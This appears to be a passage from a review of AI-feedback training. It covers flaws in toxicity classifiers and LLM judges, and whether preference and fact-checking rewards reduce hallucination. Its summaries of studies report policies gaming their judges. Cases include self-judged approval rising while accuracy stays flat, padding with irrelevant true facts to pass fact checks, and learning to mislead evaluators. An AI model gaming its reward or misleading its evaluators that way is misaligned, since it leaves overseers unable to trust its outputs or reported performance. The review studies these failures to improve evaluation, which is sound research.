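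Perspective also scores each text without its context, so it can't distinguish a slur used against someone from one that is quoted or reclaimed, and it tends to miss hatred expressed in polite words. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A typical continuation in RealToxicityPrompts fits within that limit, but a chatbot's answer can easily be several times as long, and abuse after the cutoff would not affect the score.

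Some scoring errors affect particular groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The last two uses can reinforce each other's errors. If Perspective wrongly flags text by gay writers, the filter removes that text from the training data, and the model then scores better because it rarely produces anything similar. Training a model on Perspective's labels and then grading it with Perspective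 causes the same problem, and some well-known methods for reducing toxicity did this.

### Rescoring the same text

A flawed measure can still be useful for comparisons if it stays the same, but Perspective changed because Jigsaw retrained it from time to time. Jigsaw had good reason to do this, since slurs and coded insults change, but it didn't number the versions and warned users that it couldn't announce every update.

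Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in early 2023 by using the service to rescore the text in RealToxicityPrompts, which was first scored in 2020. The text was unchanged, but the number of sentence openings counted as toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

Rescoring also changed the rankings in HELM, a public comparison of language models run by researchers at Stanford. HELM had scored 37 models as they were added over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved answers together, 13 models got a different toxic fraction, which shifted 24 places in the ranking. An OpenAI model called text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had similar scores, so small changes moved them a long way.

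Methods for reducing toxicity were affected too. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, without any further training. This apparent improvement is about as large as some papers report for a new method. Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own model afresh. Because newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, this favoured the newest method.

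Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer. If researchers collect a policy's answers from before and after training and score them all on the same day, they use the same version of the scorer for both sets. The drops that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report are probably sound in this respect, if each team scored its answers at around the same time. But their numbers can't be compared with a result from 2021.

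### What replaces Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity service.

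Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, so that researchers can keep studying its behaviour and compare new classifiers with it. The archive can't provide scores for a newly trained policy, because the policy's answers are new text. From January 2027, studies of AI feedback will have to measure toxicity with a different tool, and their results won't be comparable with earlier results on RealToxicityPrompts.

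Each of the obvious replacements for Perspective shares some of its problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative and the source of the classifier that Wehner and Fritz used, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone. However, researchers can download a copy and keep it unchanged. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing the name. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are more flexible because they take a written definition of what to flag, but their results depend on how each team words that definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and otherwise a downloadable classifier whose scores someone has checked against real frequencies.

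### Mistaking "you" for abuse

General-purpose language models are another likely replacement, and many developers already use them to label training data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested how well they recognise toxicity in 1.25 million comments from news sites. Several people, usually four, had rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half said it was. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters. It often mislabelled ordinary comments as toxic when they addressed another person.

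| Uses of "you" and related words | Flagged by Claude Haiku | Flagged by a single rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

*Share of non-toxic comments that each flagged as toxic, from Yue and Vance. The single rater's choices are compared with the majority of the other raters.*

Yue and Vance have good evidence that rudeness the raters missed doesn't fully explain the link between "you" and Haiku's flags, even though people do tend to say "you" when they argue. Among comments in which no rater had seen any toxicity or insult, Haiku still flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more.

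They also swapped pronouns in the comments. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, changing "you" to "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged as toxic from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun itself must therefore be part of the cause of these false flags.

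Six other language models showed the same tendency. When Yue and Vance set every model to flag as many comments as the raters did, each flagged harmless comments that used "you" four or more times at least three times as often as those that never used it. Detoxify did too, but its false alarm rate started low, at 2.6%, and rose to 8.4%.

It is less clear that this bias affects chatbot training. Yue and Vance also ran Haiku on conversations between people and chatbots, where well over half of the harmless turns address the other party. In these conversations, the word "you" made almost no difference to Haiku's false alarm rate, which was 0.2 points lower with the word than without it. Haiku still flagged turns with three or more uses more often than turns with none, so some bias may remain.

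Comparing answers in pairs gives some further protection, because a bias against the word "you" doesn't affect the choice when both answers address the user equally often. The bias could matter when one answer addresses the user and the other doesn't, for example when a warm reply to someone in distress is compared with a general paragraph about mental health. Yue and Vance had the models judge texts one at a time, so we can't tell from their experiment how often the bias would change a label.

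Training on replies to online comments is more exposed to classifier bias. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the policy replied to commenters from the same news sites, and a classifier scored each reply separately. If the classifier gave higher toxicity scores to replies containing "you", the policy could have lowered its score partly by referring to commenters in the third person instead of addressing them. Counting the pronouns before and after training would be an easy check.

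### How high agreement can hide the error

As with labellers, a judge's overall agreement with people doesn't show whether its errors follow a pattern. A pattern matters for a judge because a claim about training depends on the difference between answers from before training and answers from after it.

Suppose that a judge catches 80% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true share of toxic answers is t, the judge will flag

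0.8 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

When training lowers t from 10% to 4%, the flagged share falls from 12.5% to 8%, so a 6-point improvement shows up as 4.5 points. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, its scores will understate an improvement but won't show one that didn't happen.

Suppose training leaves t at 10% but makes the policy say "you" less often. If the judge is biased against the word, its false alarm rate will fall, say from 5% to 2%.

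| | Truly toxic | Flagged by the judge | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| After training | 10% | 9.8% | 96.2% |

Toxicity appears to have fallen by about a fifth, but it hasn't changed. Someone who checked the judge against human ratings would find agreement above 93% both times and might well conclude that the drop was real.

Yue and Vance found a real case of this in the news comments. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in the human ratings, but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Deeper replies are more likely to address someone, so Haiku wrongly labels more of them toxic. Adding an instruction that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic made the false trend steeper.

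They also worked out how wrong a judge's results could be even when it agreed closely with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect match. A judge with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it got wrong.

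Choosing the judge that agrees best with the raters doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. On a smaller sample, Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many comments as the raters had. Haiku's kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. But Gemma's scores correctly showed toxicity falling with depth, while Haiku's still showed it rising.

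## Do general AI preference labels also reduce hallucination?

In ordinary AI feedback, the labeller only picks the better of two answers, usually without a source to check them against. There is little evidence that training on these labels reduces hallucination, and several experiments suggest that it can make models hallucinate more.

The hopeful evidence comes from Reddit summaries in Google's study, where Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details when the policy trained on AI labels did not. One summary gave the author's age as 20, although the post didn't mention or imply an age. The first version of the paper reported that RLAIF "appears less likely to hallucinate". The published version added a blind rating of 70 examples, which found no significant difference.

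A test that small could detect only a large difference. Suppose the raters saw 70 summaries from each policy, and one in five contained an invented detail. The standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 70), or 6.8 percentage points, so a gap would have to be at least about 13 points to count as significant.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence on whether RLAIF reduces hallucination. Lee and colleagues compared the RLAIF policy with one trained on human labels, not with the supervised baseline, so both kinds of training could have made hallucination worse. Summarising is also a favourable case, because the labeller was given the original post. In the helpfulness conversations, the labeller had no such source, and Lee and colleagues measured only which answers people preferred.

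### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

Li and colleagues at Tencent, whose RLAIF experiment also lowered toxicity, tested a much wider range of questions. They started with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained it further on Chinese and English text, and fine-tuned it on answers from GPT models. They then collected nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts, with one from this model, four from similar models, and four from others such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had GPT-3.5 compare the answers in pairs, reasoning before it chose and judging each pair in both orders.

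People checked 500 of these comparisons in each main category. The table's last column shows a second method, in which GPT-3.5 first compared each final answer with a known solution. A correct answer always beat a wrong one, two wrong answers counted as a tie, and GPT-3.5 judged the reasoning only when both answers were correct.

| Type of prompt | Labels right, ordinary method | Labels right, final answers checked |
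|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

*From Li and colleagues, who left ties out of the count. They used the second method only for mathematics and multiple choice.*

On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary labels were no better than chance. On open questions, GPT-3.5 preferred the same answer as people 78% of the time, but this doesn't show that it could tell true answers from false ones.

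The mistakes were also far from random. A reward model trained on the ordinary labels correctly predicted 85% of the labels it had not seen. Always picking the answer that people preferred would have matched only about 59% of them. The two figures come from different samples of pairs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The reward model must have learned something else that GPT-3.5 consistently favoured. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores to detailed and stylish answers, even when it should have judged them on correctness.

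About 20 outside annotators then judged the trained models on 240 new Chinese prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They recorded which of two answers they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| | Satisfactory answers out of 240 | Share satisfactory | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 151 | 62.9% | – |
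| Ordinary RLAIF, early in training | 150 | 62.5% | 51% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, middle | 140 | 58.3% | 58% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, late | 131 | 54.6% | 54% |
| Final answers checked, middle | 156 | 65.0% | 57% |

*Percentages from Li and colleagues. The counts follow from them.*

By the middle of training, people preferred the new model's answers to the old one's but found fewer of them satisfactory. Its average score on four standard tests of exam knowledge, school mathematics and programming fell from 47.3 to 39.4. When training included checks of final answers, the average stayed at 47.3, but it also fell with longer training. Stopping ordinary RLAIF early avoided most of the damage, but at that point people barely preferred the new model to the old one.

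The win rate of 58% is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in satisfaction is only 11 answers. With two independent sets of 240 prompts, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, roughly as large as the fall itself. Both models answered the same prompts, however, so the better test counts the verdicts that changed. If *b* answers went from satisfactory to unsatisfactory and *c* went the other way, the fall is significant when

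(b − c) / √(b + c) > 1.96

Since b − c is 11, this requires that no more than 31 verdicts changed. The results by category show that at least 15 did, of which at least 13 got worse and at least two got better. Li and colleagues don't give the total, so the fall may or may not be significant. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because satisfaction kept falling as training continued.

The improved method beat the baseline by five answers. At least 13 verdicts changed in that comparison, which is too many for a net gain of five to be statistically significant. The improved method's 16-answer lead over ordinary RLAIF is better evidence, especially as it did at least as well in all 12 categories. The safety category had only 20 prompts, so ordinary RLAIF's 5-point gain there amounts to one answer.

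None of these figures is a hallucination rate. The number of satisfactory answers to open questions stayed at 19 out of 20, and on a separate set of knowledge questions it rose from 9 to 10. Most of the losses were in classifying, extracting, summarising and rewriting text, and in reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to errors of correctness and truthfulness, but their evidence is their own reading of the answers.

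Their two published examples show how an answer can become more attractive and less accurate. When a user asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the baseline correctly answered $28.75. The RLAIF model gave the same total but also showed how it calculated the tip, so people preferred its answer. Another user asked for the line that follows a famous phrase in the *Book of Songs*, an ancient Chinese anthology. The baseline gave only that line. The RLAIF model quoted more of the poem and added a long explanation. The annotators marked the explanation as unsatisfactory because it described the poem inaccurately.

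### Why the labels reward invented detail

A labeller that can't check a claim can still detect that an answer is specific, thorough and confident. In good answers, these qualities often accompany knowledge of the subject, so favouring them is reasonable. Training on these labels then makes the policy more specific on every subject, including those it has learned little about.

A simple model shows how good the labeller would have to be to prevent this. Suppose that each detail earns an answer 1 point, unless the labeller notices that the detail is false and takes off 3 points. If a detail is true with probability p, and the labeller notices falsehoods with probability k, adding the detail changes the expected reward by

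1 − 4 × k × (1 − p)

| Falsehoods the labeller notices | Adding a detail pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% |

The labeller in this example penalises a falsehood it detects three times as heavily as it rewards a detail. If it detects only 30% of falsehoods, adding details that are false four times out of five still increases the policy's reward, and if it detects none, adding any detail does.

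Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this question in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people, had the resulting model judge its own answers for general quality, and trained it on those judgments with DPO. An automatic checker then split the answers into short statements and looked for support for each one in reference texts.

| Model | Biographies | Factual questions from AlpacaEval | Questions from FAVA |
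|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 21.1 true, 26.8 false | 16.7 true, 29.0 false | 21.2 true, 25.8 false |
| After DPO on its own labels | 24.6 true, 35.0 false | 22.9 true, 34.6 false | 28.1 true, 26.8 false |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.4 true, 43.6 false | 22.3 true, 36.4 false | 28.0 true, 31.3 false |

*Average number of statements per answer, from Lin and colleagues. AlpacaEval and FAVA are collections of test prompts.*

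GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the baseline's 73% of the time. In the biographies, though, DPO added a net 11.7 statements per answer, and 8.2 of these (70%) were false, compared with 56% of the baseline's statements. On the FAVA questions, nearly all the extra statements were true. This difference may be because the biographies included little-known people. For one obscure actress, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the baseline's answer was fairly short.

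Even a labeller that prefers the more accurate answer may not prevent this. In a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues built preference pairs without a judging model. The model wrote the preferred biographies with access to retrieved documents and the rejected ones without it. About 55% of the statements in the preferred biographies were true, compared with 39% in the rejected ones. Yet after DPO on these pairs, the share of true statements in the policy's own biographies fell from 36% to 24%, because it had learned to imitate text written with the documents but had no access to them itself. Something similar may have happened at Tencent, where many of the answers that GPT-3.5 compared came from stronger models with more factual knowledge than the policy.

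### Do stronger labellers fix it?

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are obsolete, and a better labeller should detect more falsehoods, but it may still favour long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on GPT-4o's labels with DPO on labels from a crude rule that always prefers the larger model's answer. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. That is not evidence of more false statements, but it does mean that a newer labeller can still push a policy towards longer answers, which can contribute to hallucination.

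A broader test gives mixed results. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models with ordinary DPO. Their preference labels came from both people and models, and some of the answers were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones.

| Model | Hallucination rate before | After ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
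| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |

The rate rose in five models and fell in two, but most of the changes are small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that there were 500 test prompts. If so, only the rises in the last two rows and the fall in the first are clearly larger than chance would usually produce, and the fall is the largest of the three. On a separate set of 805 prompts, the rate rose in six of the seven models, mostly by small amounts.

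The judge is a bigger problem because it counted some answers as hallucinations for being harmful rather than false. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 without any sources, and anything below 5 counted as a hallucination. It gave a 1 to a reply that went along with a request to break into encrypted messages, partly because the reply promoted illegal activity.

A second comparison in the same study better isolates the effect of the labels. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark each training answer as factual or not, then reversed every label that favoured a false answer over a factual one. In all five models tested, ordinary DPO on the corrected labels gave a lower hallucination rate than DPO on the original labels. For Qwen2-7B, the rate was 17.6% instead of 23.8%, slightly below its rate before DPO. GPT-4o-mini both corrected the labels and graded the results, which may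 exaggerate the benefit, but the drop is consistent with the idea that the original labels had rewarded falsehoods.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because each answer is right or wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou made the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of DPO on its own verdicts, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not rise in this way.

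A larger judge was of limited help. The share of wrong answers accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which played no part in the training, rose from 57% to 77%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55%. The policy had learned to make errors that language models generally accept, so replacing the labeller with another language model would not have exposed them.

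The damage was much smaller when the policy was usually right. Only wrong answers can be falsely approved, and with normal reasoning about 16% of the mathematics answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 89% of the model's answers were already truthful, and Zhou found no inflated approval. This test is the part of the study closest to hallucination, and it suggests that models may be fairly safe from this problem on familiar topics. The problem could be much larger for obscure facts, where most of a model's answers may be wrong.

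When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems when it tried. The order seems to matter a great deal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), judges that saw a wrong answer often repeated its mistake even when instructed to solve the problem independently.

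The best evidence in favour of judging without a reference comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026), which trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics. The rewards came from a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training with the answer key. Random rewards raised it by less than one percentage point. The judge was not given the solutions to the training problems, although it was first calibrated on 1,024 other answers known to be right or wrong.

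This result is compatible with Zhou's. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, and the policy already solved most problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, but it ended slightly behind one trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers work for the company that built the judge. A more basic limit is that reasoning can help a capable judge find a mistake in a calculation, but not work out where a little-known person was born.

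### Human labels have the same weakness

AI feedback can't be blamed for all of this. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels, so their experiment can't show whether human labels would have done less damage. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with human preference labels, made more false statements than the model trained on its own judgments in all three FLAME tests. Human feedback clearly didn't prevent the problem, though the two models differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison of the labels.

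People who lack the time or sources to check an answer are in much the same position as a model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn from human labelers to score confident, fluent answers higher. Zhou cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people and reward models both rated convincingly written answers above correct ones, and a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

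However, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the effect of human feedback on hallucination as still debated, and note that OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following models became more truthful on several tests. OpenAI's labels came from screened contractors, so how carefully people label may matter as much as whether the labeller is a person or a model.

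## Does feedback that checks facts work better?

Developers can have a model check each factual claim against a reference text, such as Wikipedia or web search results, and train on the outcome. This works considerably better than asking which answer is better. Several of the experiments below cut the rate of false statements by more than a third, although some gains shrink on new kinds of questions, and part of the improvement comes from the reference text rather than the AI that reads it.

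### From claims to labels

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma, and the policy writes that he was born in Paris in 1951 and is a renowned flutist. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar answer to explain its method, which a lot of later work builds on.

First, a language model splits the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own: Ma was born in 1951, he was born in Paris, and he plays the flute. A program then fetches passages about Ma, and another model decides whether the passages support each claim. According to Wikipedia, Ma was born in Paris in 1955 and plays the cello, so one of the three claims is supported and the answer scores 0.33.

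The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each gets a score in this way. If another answer says only that Ma is a cellist from Paris, both of its claims pass and it scores 1. The second answer is then labelled as preferred over the first, and DPO can train directly on the pair. Reinforcement learning can instead use the score as the reward.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. A model turns each claim into a question, such as what year Yo-Yo Ma was born, and a language model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer, so if 12 of the 20 answers are 1955, the score is 0.6. The questions need careful wording because an ambiguous one can lower the score. If asked what Ma plays, the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, even if it would consistently answer the cello to a clearer question.

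Oddly, this score doesn't depend on what the claim says. If the model answers "the cello" all 20 times, the claim that Ma plays the flute still gets a perfect 1. The method works anyway, presumably because a model that always answers "the cello" rarely writes that Ma is a flutist, and most of its false claims concern questions on which its answers vary. But the method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

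### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence?

Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, both now long obsolete. They used ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, which gave 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in all. They also used a similar number of pairs of answers about medical conditions. Llama 1 wrote all the biographies and answers and supplied the confidence scores, even when Llama 2 was the model being trained.

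| Share of claims that were true | Llama 1, biographies | Llama 1, medicine | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 2, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 56.8% | 63.0% | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| DPO on confidence labels | 78.3% | 64.2% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| DPO on Wikipedia labels | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.5% | 78.3% |

For biographies, the confidence labels produced 88% as much improvement as labels checked against Wikipedia with Llama 1, and 75% as much with Llama 2. For medicine, the figures were only 16% and 47%. One reason may be that many medical questions have several right answers. A model can name a different correct symptom of a stroke each time it is asked, and the method counts that variation as uncertainty.

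FactScore, the procedure that made the Wikipedia labels, was also used to score the test, which gives those labels an advantage. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check the Llama 1 policy's output against Wikipedia articles. In biographies, they found that the share of true claims rose by 26 points, close to the 25 that FactScore measured. In medicine, they found a rise of 18 points where FactScore measured 27, so perhaps a third of the measured gain was spurious. People didn't check the policies trained on confidence labels.

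The test covered 59 new people and 50 new conditions but used the same two kinds of questions as training. The main side effect Tian and colleagues noticed was that the trained models wrote plainer sentences, sometimes with events out of order. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama 1 model less conversational than its baseline on 31 of 40 questions.

### Scoring fresh answers during training

The pairs in that experiment came from answers collected before training, so they couldn't correct mistakes the policy picked up later. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, scored the answers the policy wrote during training. They used VeriScore, which checks each claim against Google results. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, far too slow for reinforcement learning, but running the checks in parallel brought this below five seconds.

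They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested several rewards. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | True claims, share | True claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of true claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
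| Share of true claims, and beating the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row has the best factual scores but the worst answers. In an early experiment, a policy had little information about an immigration lawyer named Leon Wildes. Its answer stated this in one sentence, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law, all of which would pass a fact check. To prevent such answers, Chen and colleagues at Meta added a small bonus whenever a language model judged the new answer better than the original model's. Their best policy therefore learned from both fact checks and an ordinary preference judgment.

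They present this reinforcement learning as much better than DPO, which reached almost the same share of true claims (67.8%) but produced answers that GPT-4o preferred only 37.8% of the time. But the DPO labels depended only on the share of true claims, so it is fairer to compare DPO with the policy rewarded for that share alone, whose answers won 43.5% of the time. The bonus for better answers therefore accounts for more of the difference than the change of method does. Nearly half of the improvement in accuracy came before any reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning the model on the most accurate of ten of its own answers to each question raised the share of true claims to 55.9%.

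The final test again used VeriScore, but different models did the splitting and checking. This protects against the quirks of one checking model, but not against flaws in the procedure. No people checked the answers. The improvement ranged from 19 to 33 points across all six sets of factual questions, although the training prompts partly imitated one of them. The team measured helpfulness on the same questions, but did not test skills such as mathematics or coding.

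### All or nothing

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are true can encourage guessing. Adding a claim raises the expected share whenever that claim is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. If half the claims in an answer are wrong, adding a guess with a 60% chance of being right raises the expected reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed this incentive. Their checker, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, compares the whole answer with passages from the web and gives a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts them and 0 otherwise. Adding a claim that is true with probability *p* multiplies the chance of a reward by *p*, so guessing never raises it. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%.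 The penalty for drifting from the starting model is then the main thing that keeps the policy from producing almost empty answers.

Looking for contradictions also changes what happens when the search fails. VeriScore gives no credit for a claim that its sources don't mention. Under the all-or-nothing rule, if the passages are irrelevant, every answer to that prompt earns 1, so the policy learns nothing from it but isn't damaged. But an answer that invents a detail about someone too obscure to appear in the passages can also earn 1.

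This study, led from the University of Washington, has the best set of comparisons of those reviewed here because it trained the same models in five ways.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
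| DPO on claim checks | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality, no sources | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward for share of true claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reward for no contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

*AlpacaEval, one of the ten ability tests, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests.*

Rewarding general quality made long answers slightly less accurate, as unchecked preference labels often do. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1. Both source-based rewards greatly reduced false claims. In long answers, the all-or-nothing reward beat the reward based on the share of true claims by only three points, or nine in the smaller Qwen3-4B, but it avoided the large AlpacaEval drop seen with the share-based reward.

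Its much larger lead on short questions comes mostly from the model learning when to say "I don't know". When it had to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, hardly changed (20.2% before training and 20.6% after).

The evidence of transfer is fairly strong, because the training prompts were real requests to chatbots, while the tests included biographies, one-line questions and multiple-choice science. Two GPT-4.1 models checked the long answers, rather than the checker used in training. The stable ability scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because Chen and colleagues at Washington ended a training run if any score on those same ability tests fell by more than 10%.

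They also had the same checker, with web passages to consult, rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no. The policy learned to write in styles that the checker rated highly, and AlpacaEval scores fell, so a labeller with sources can evidently still be biased by style.

### Which words deserve the blame?

When reinforcement learning gives a whole answer a single reward, a model that reaches the right answer through a false statement becomes more likely to repeat that statement along with everything else. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) addressed this by giving each claim its own signal.

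The training questions came with reference answers and passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o picked out each claim in the model's reasoning and marked the words that expressed it. A small checking model called HHEM then scored each claim from −1 (contradicted by the passages) to 1 (supported).

Checkers make mistakes, so the method also estimates how far to trust each score. It deletes the sentence most relevant to the claim from the passages and runs the check again. A score that barely moves probably didn't depend on that evidence. In a pilot study with human labels, three different checkers were all more accurate on claims where the deletion made a larger difference. The size of the change gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the words that express the claim receive the signal

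(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

where *r* is the claim's score and *A* is the signal for the whole answer, positive if it did better than the policy's other attempts. Suppose that *A* is 1 because the final answer was right, but one claim along the way scored −0.8.

| Change in score when the key sentence is deleted | Weight w | Signal for the claim's words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | +0.40 |

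In the first case, training makes the false claim less likely, even though the answer as a whole succeeded. In the second, the check looks unreliable, so the claim still gets some of the answer's reward. The method reversed the training signal for about one in ten marked stretches of text.

| Average over four hallucination tests | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9 | 13.5 |
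| Rewards for format and final answer only | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

*Averages calculated from the results of Xie and colleagues. Higher is better.*

About two thirds of the improvement came from rewarding right answers to the same questions, without any fact checks. Xie and colleagues gained about two more points with FARCA. FARCA's lead on TruthfulQA with the Qwen model is about 23 of 817 questions, which could be chance, but it was ahead on all four tests with both models. Removing either the link between claims and words or the estimate of trust lowered the score by about one point.

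The policy trained on English questions that combine several facts, and the gains carried over to different material, including a test in Chinese. GPT-4o picked out the claims in training and also judged the test answers, but it didn't decide which claims were true, so the overlap is a fairly minor concern.

More strangely, FARCA scored 63% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, ten points more than the version without fact checks, although the checks applied only to the factual questions. It is hard to see why they would help so much with mathematics, and the two runs may have differed in some other way. It is easier to believe that training on mathematics can make a model less truthful. Training the Qwen model only on mathematics lowered its truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 30% to 18%. The team at Meta had noticed a similar pattern in DeepSeek's models. 45% of the claims made by the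 reasoning model R1 were true, compared with 55% for the related model V3.

### When the source comes with the question

In summarising, the prompt already contains the text to check against. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, published by Huawei in October 2026) describes a reward model trained to mark the parts of an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. The model learned from a dataset in which people had marked such passages, so its feedback depends on human labels.

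If the reward model marks no text as unsupported, the answer gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus for good writing. If it marks any, the answer loses the bonus and gets a penalty equal to the marked share of its text, such as −0.1 when a tenth is marked. Early in training, most prompts were for creative writing, and towards the end nearly all were for summaries and questions about a text.

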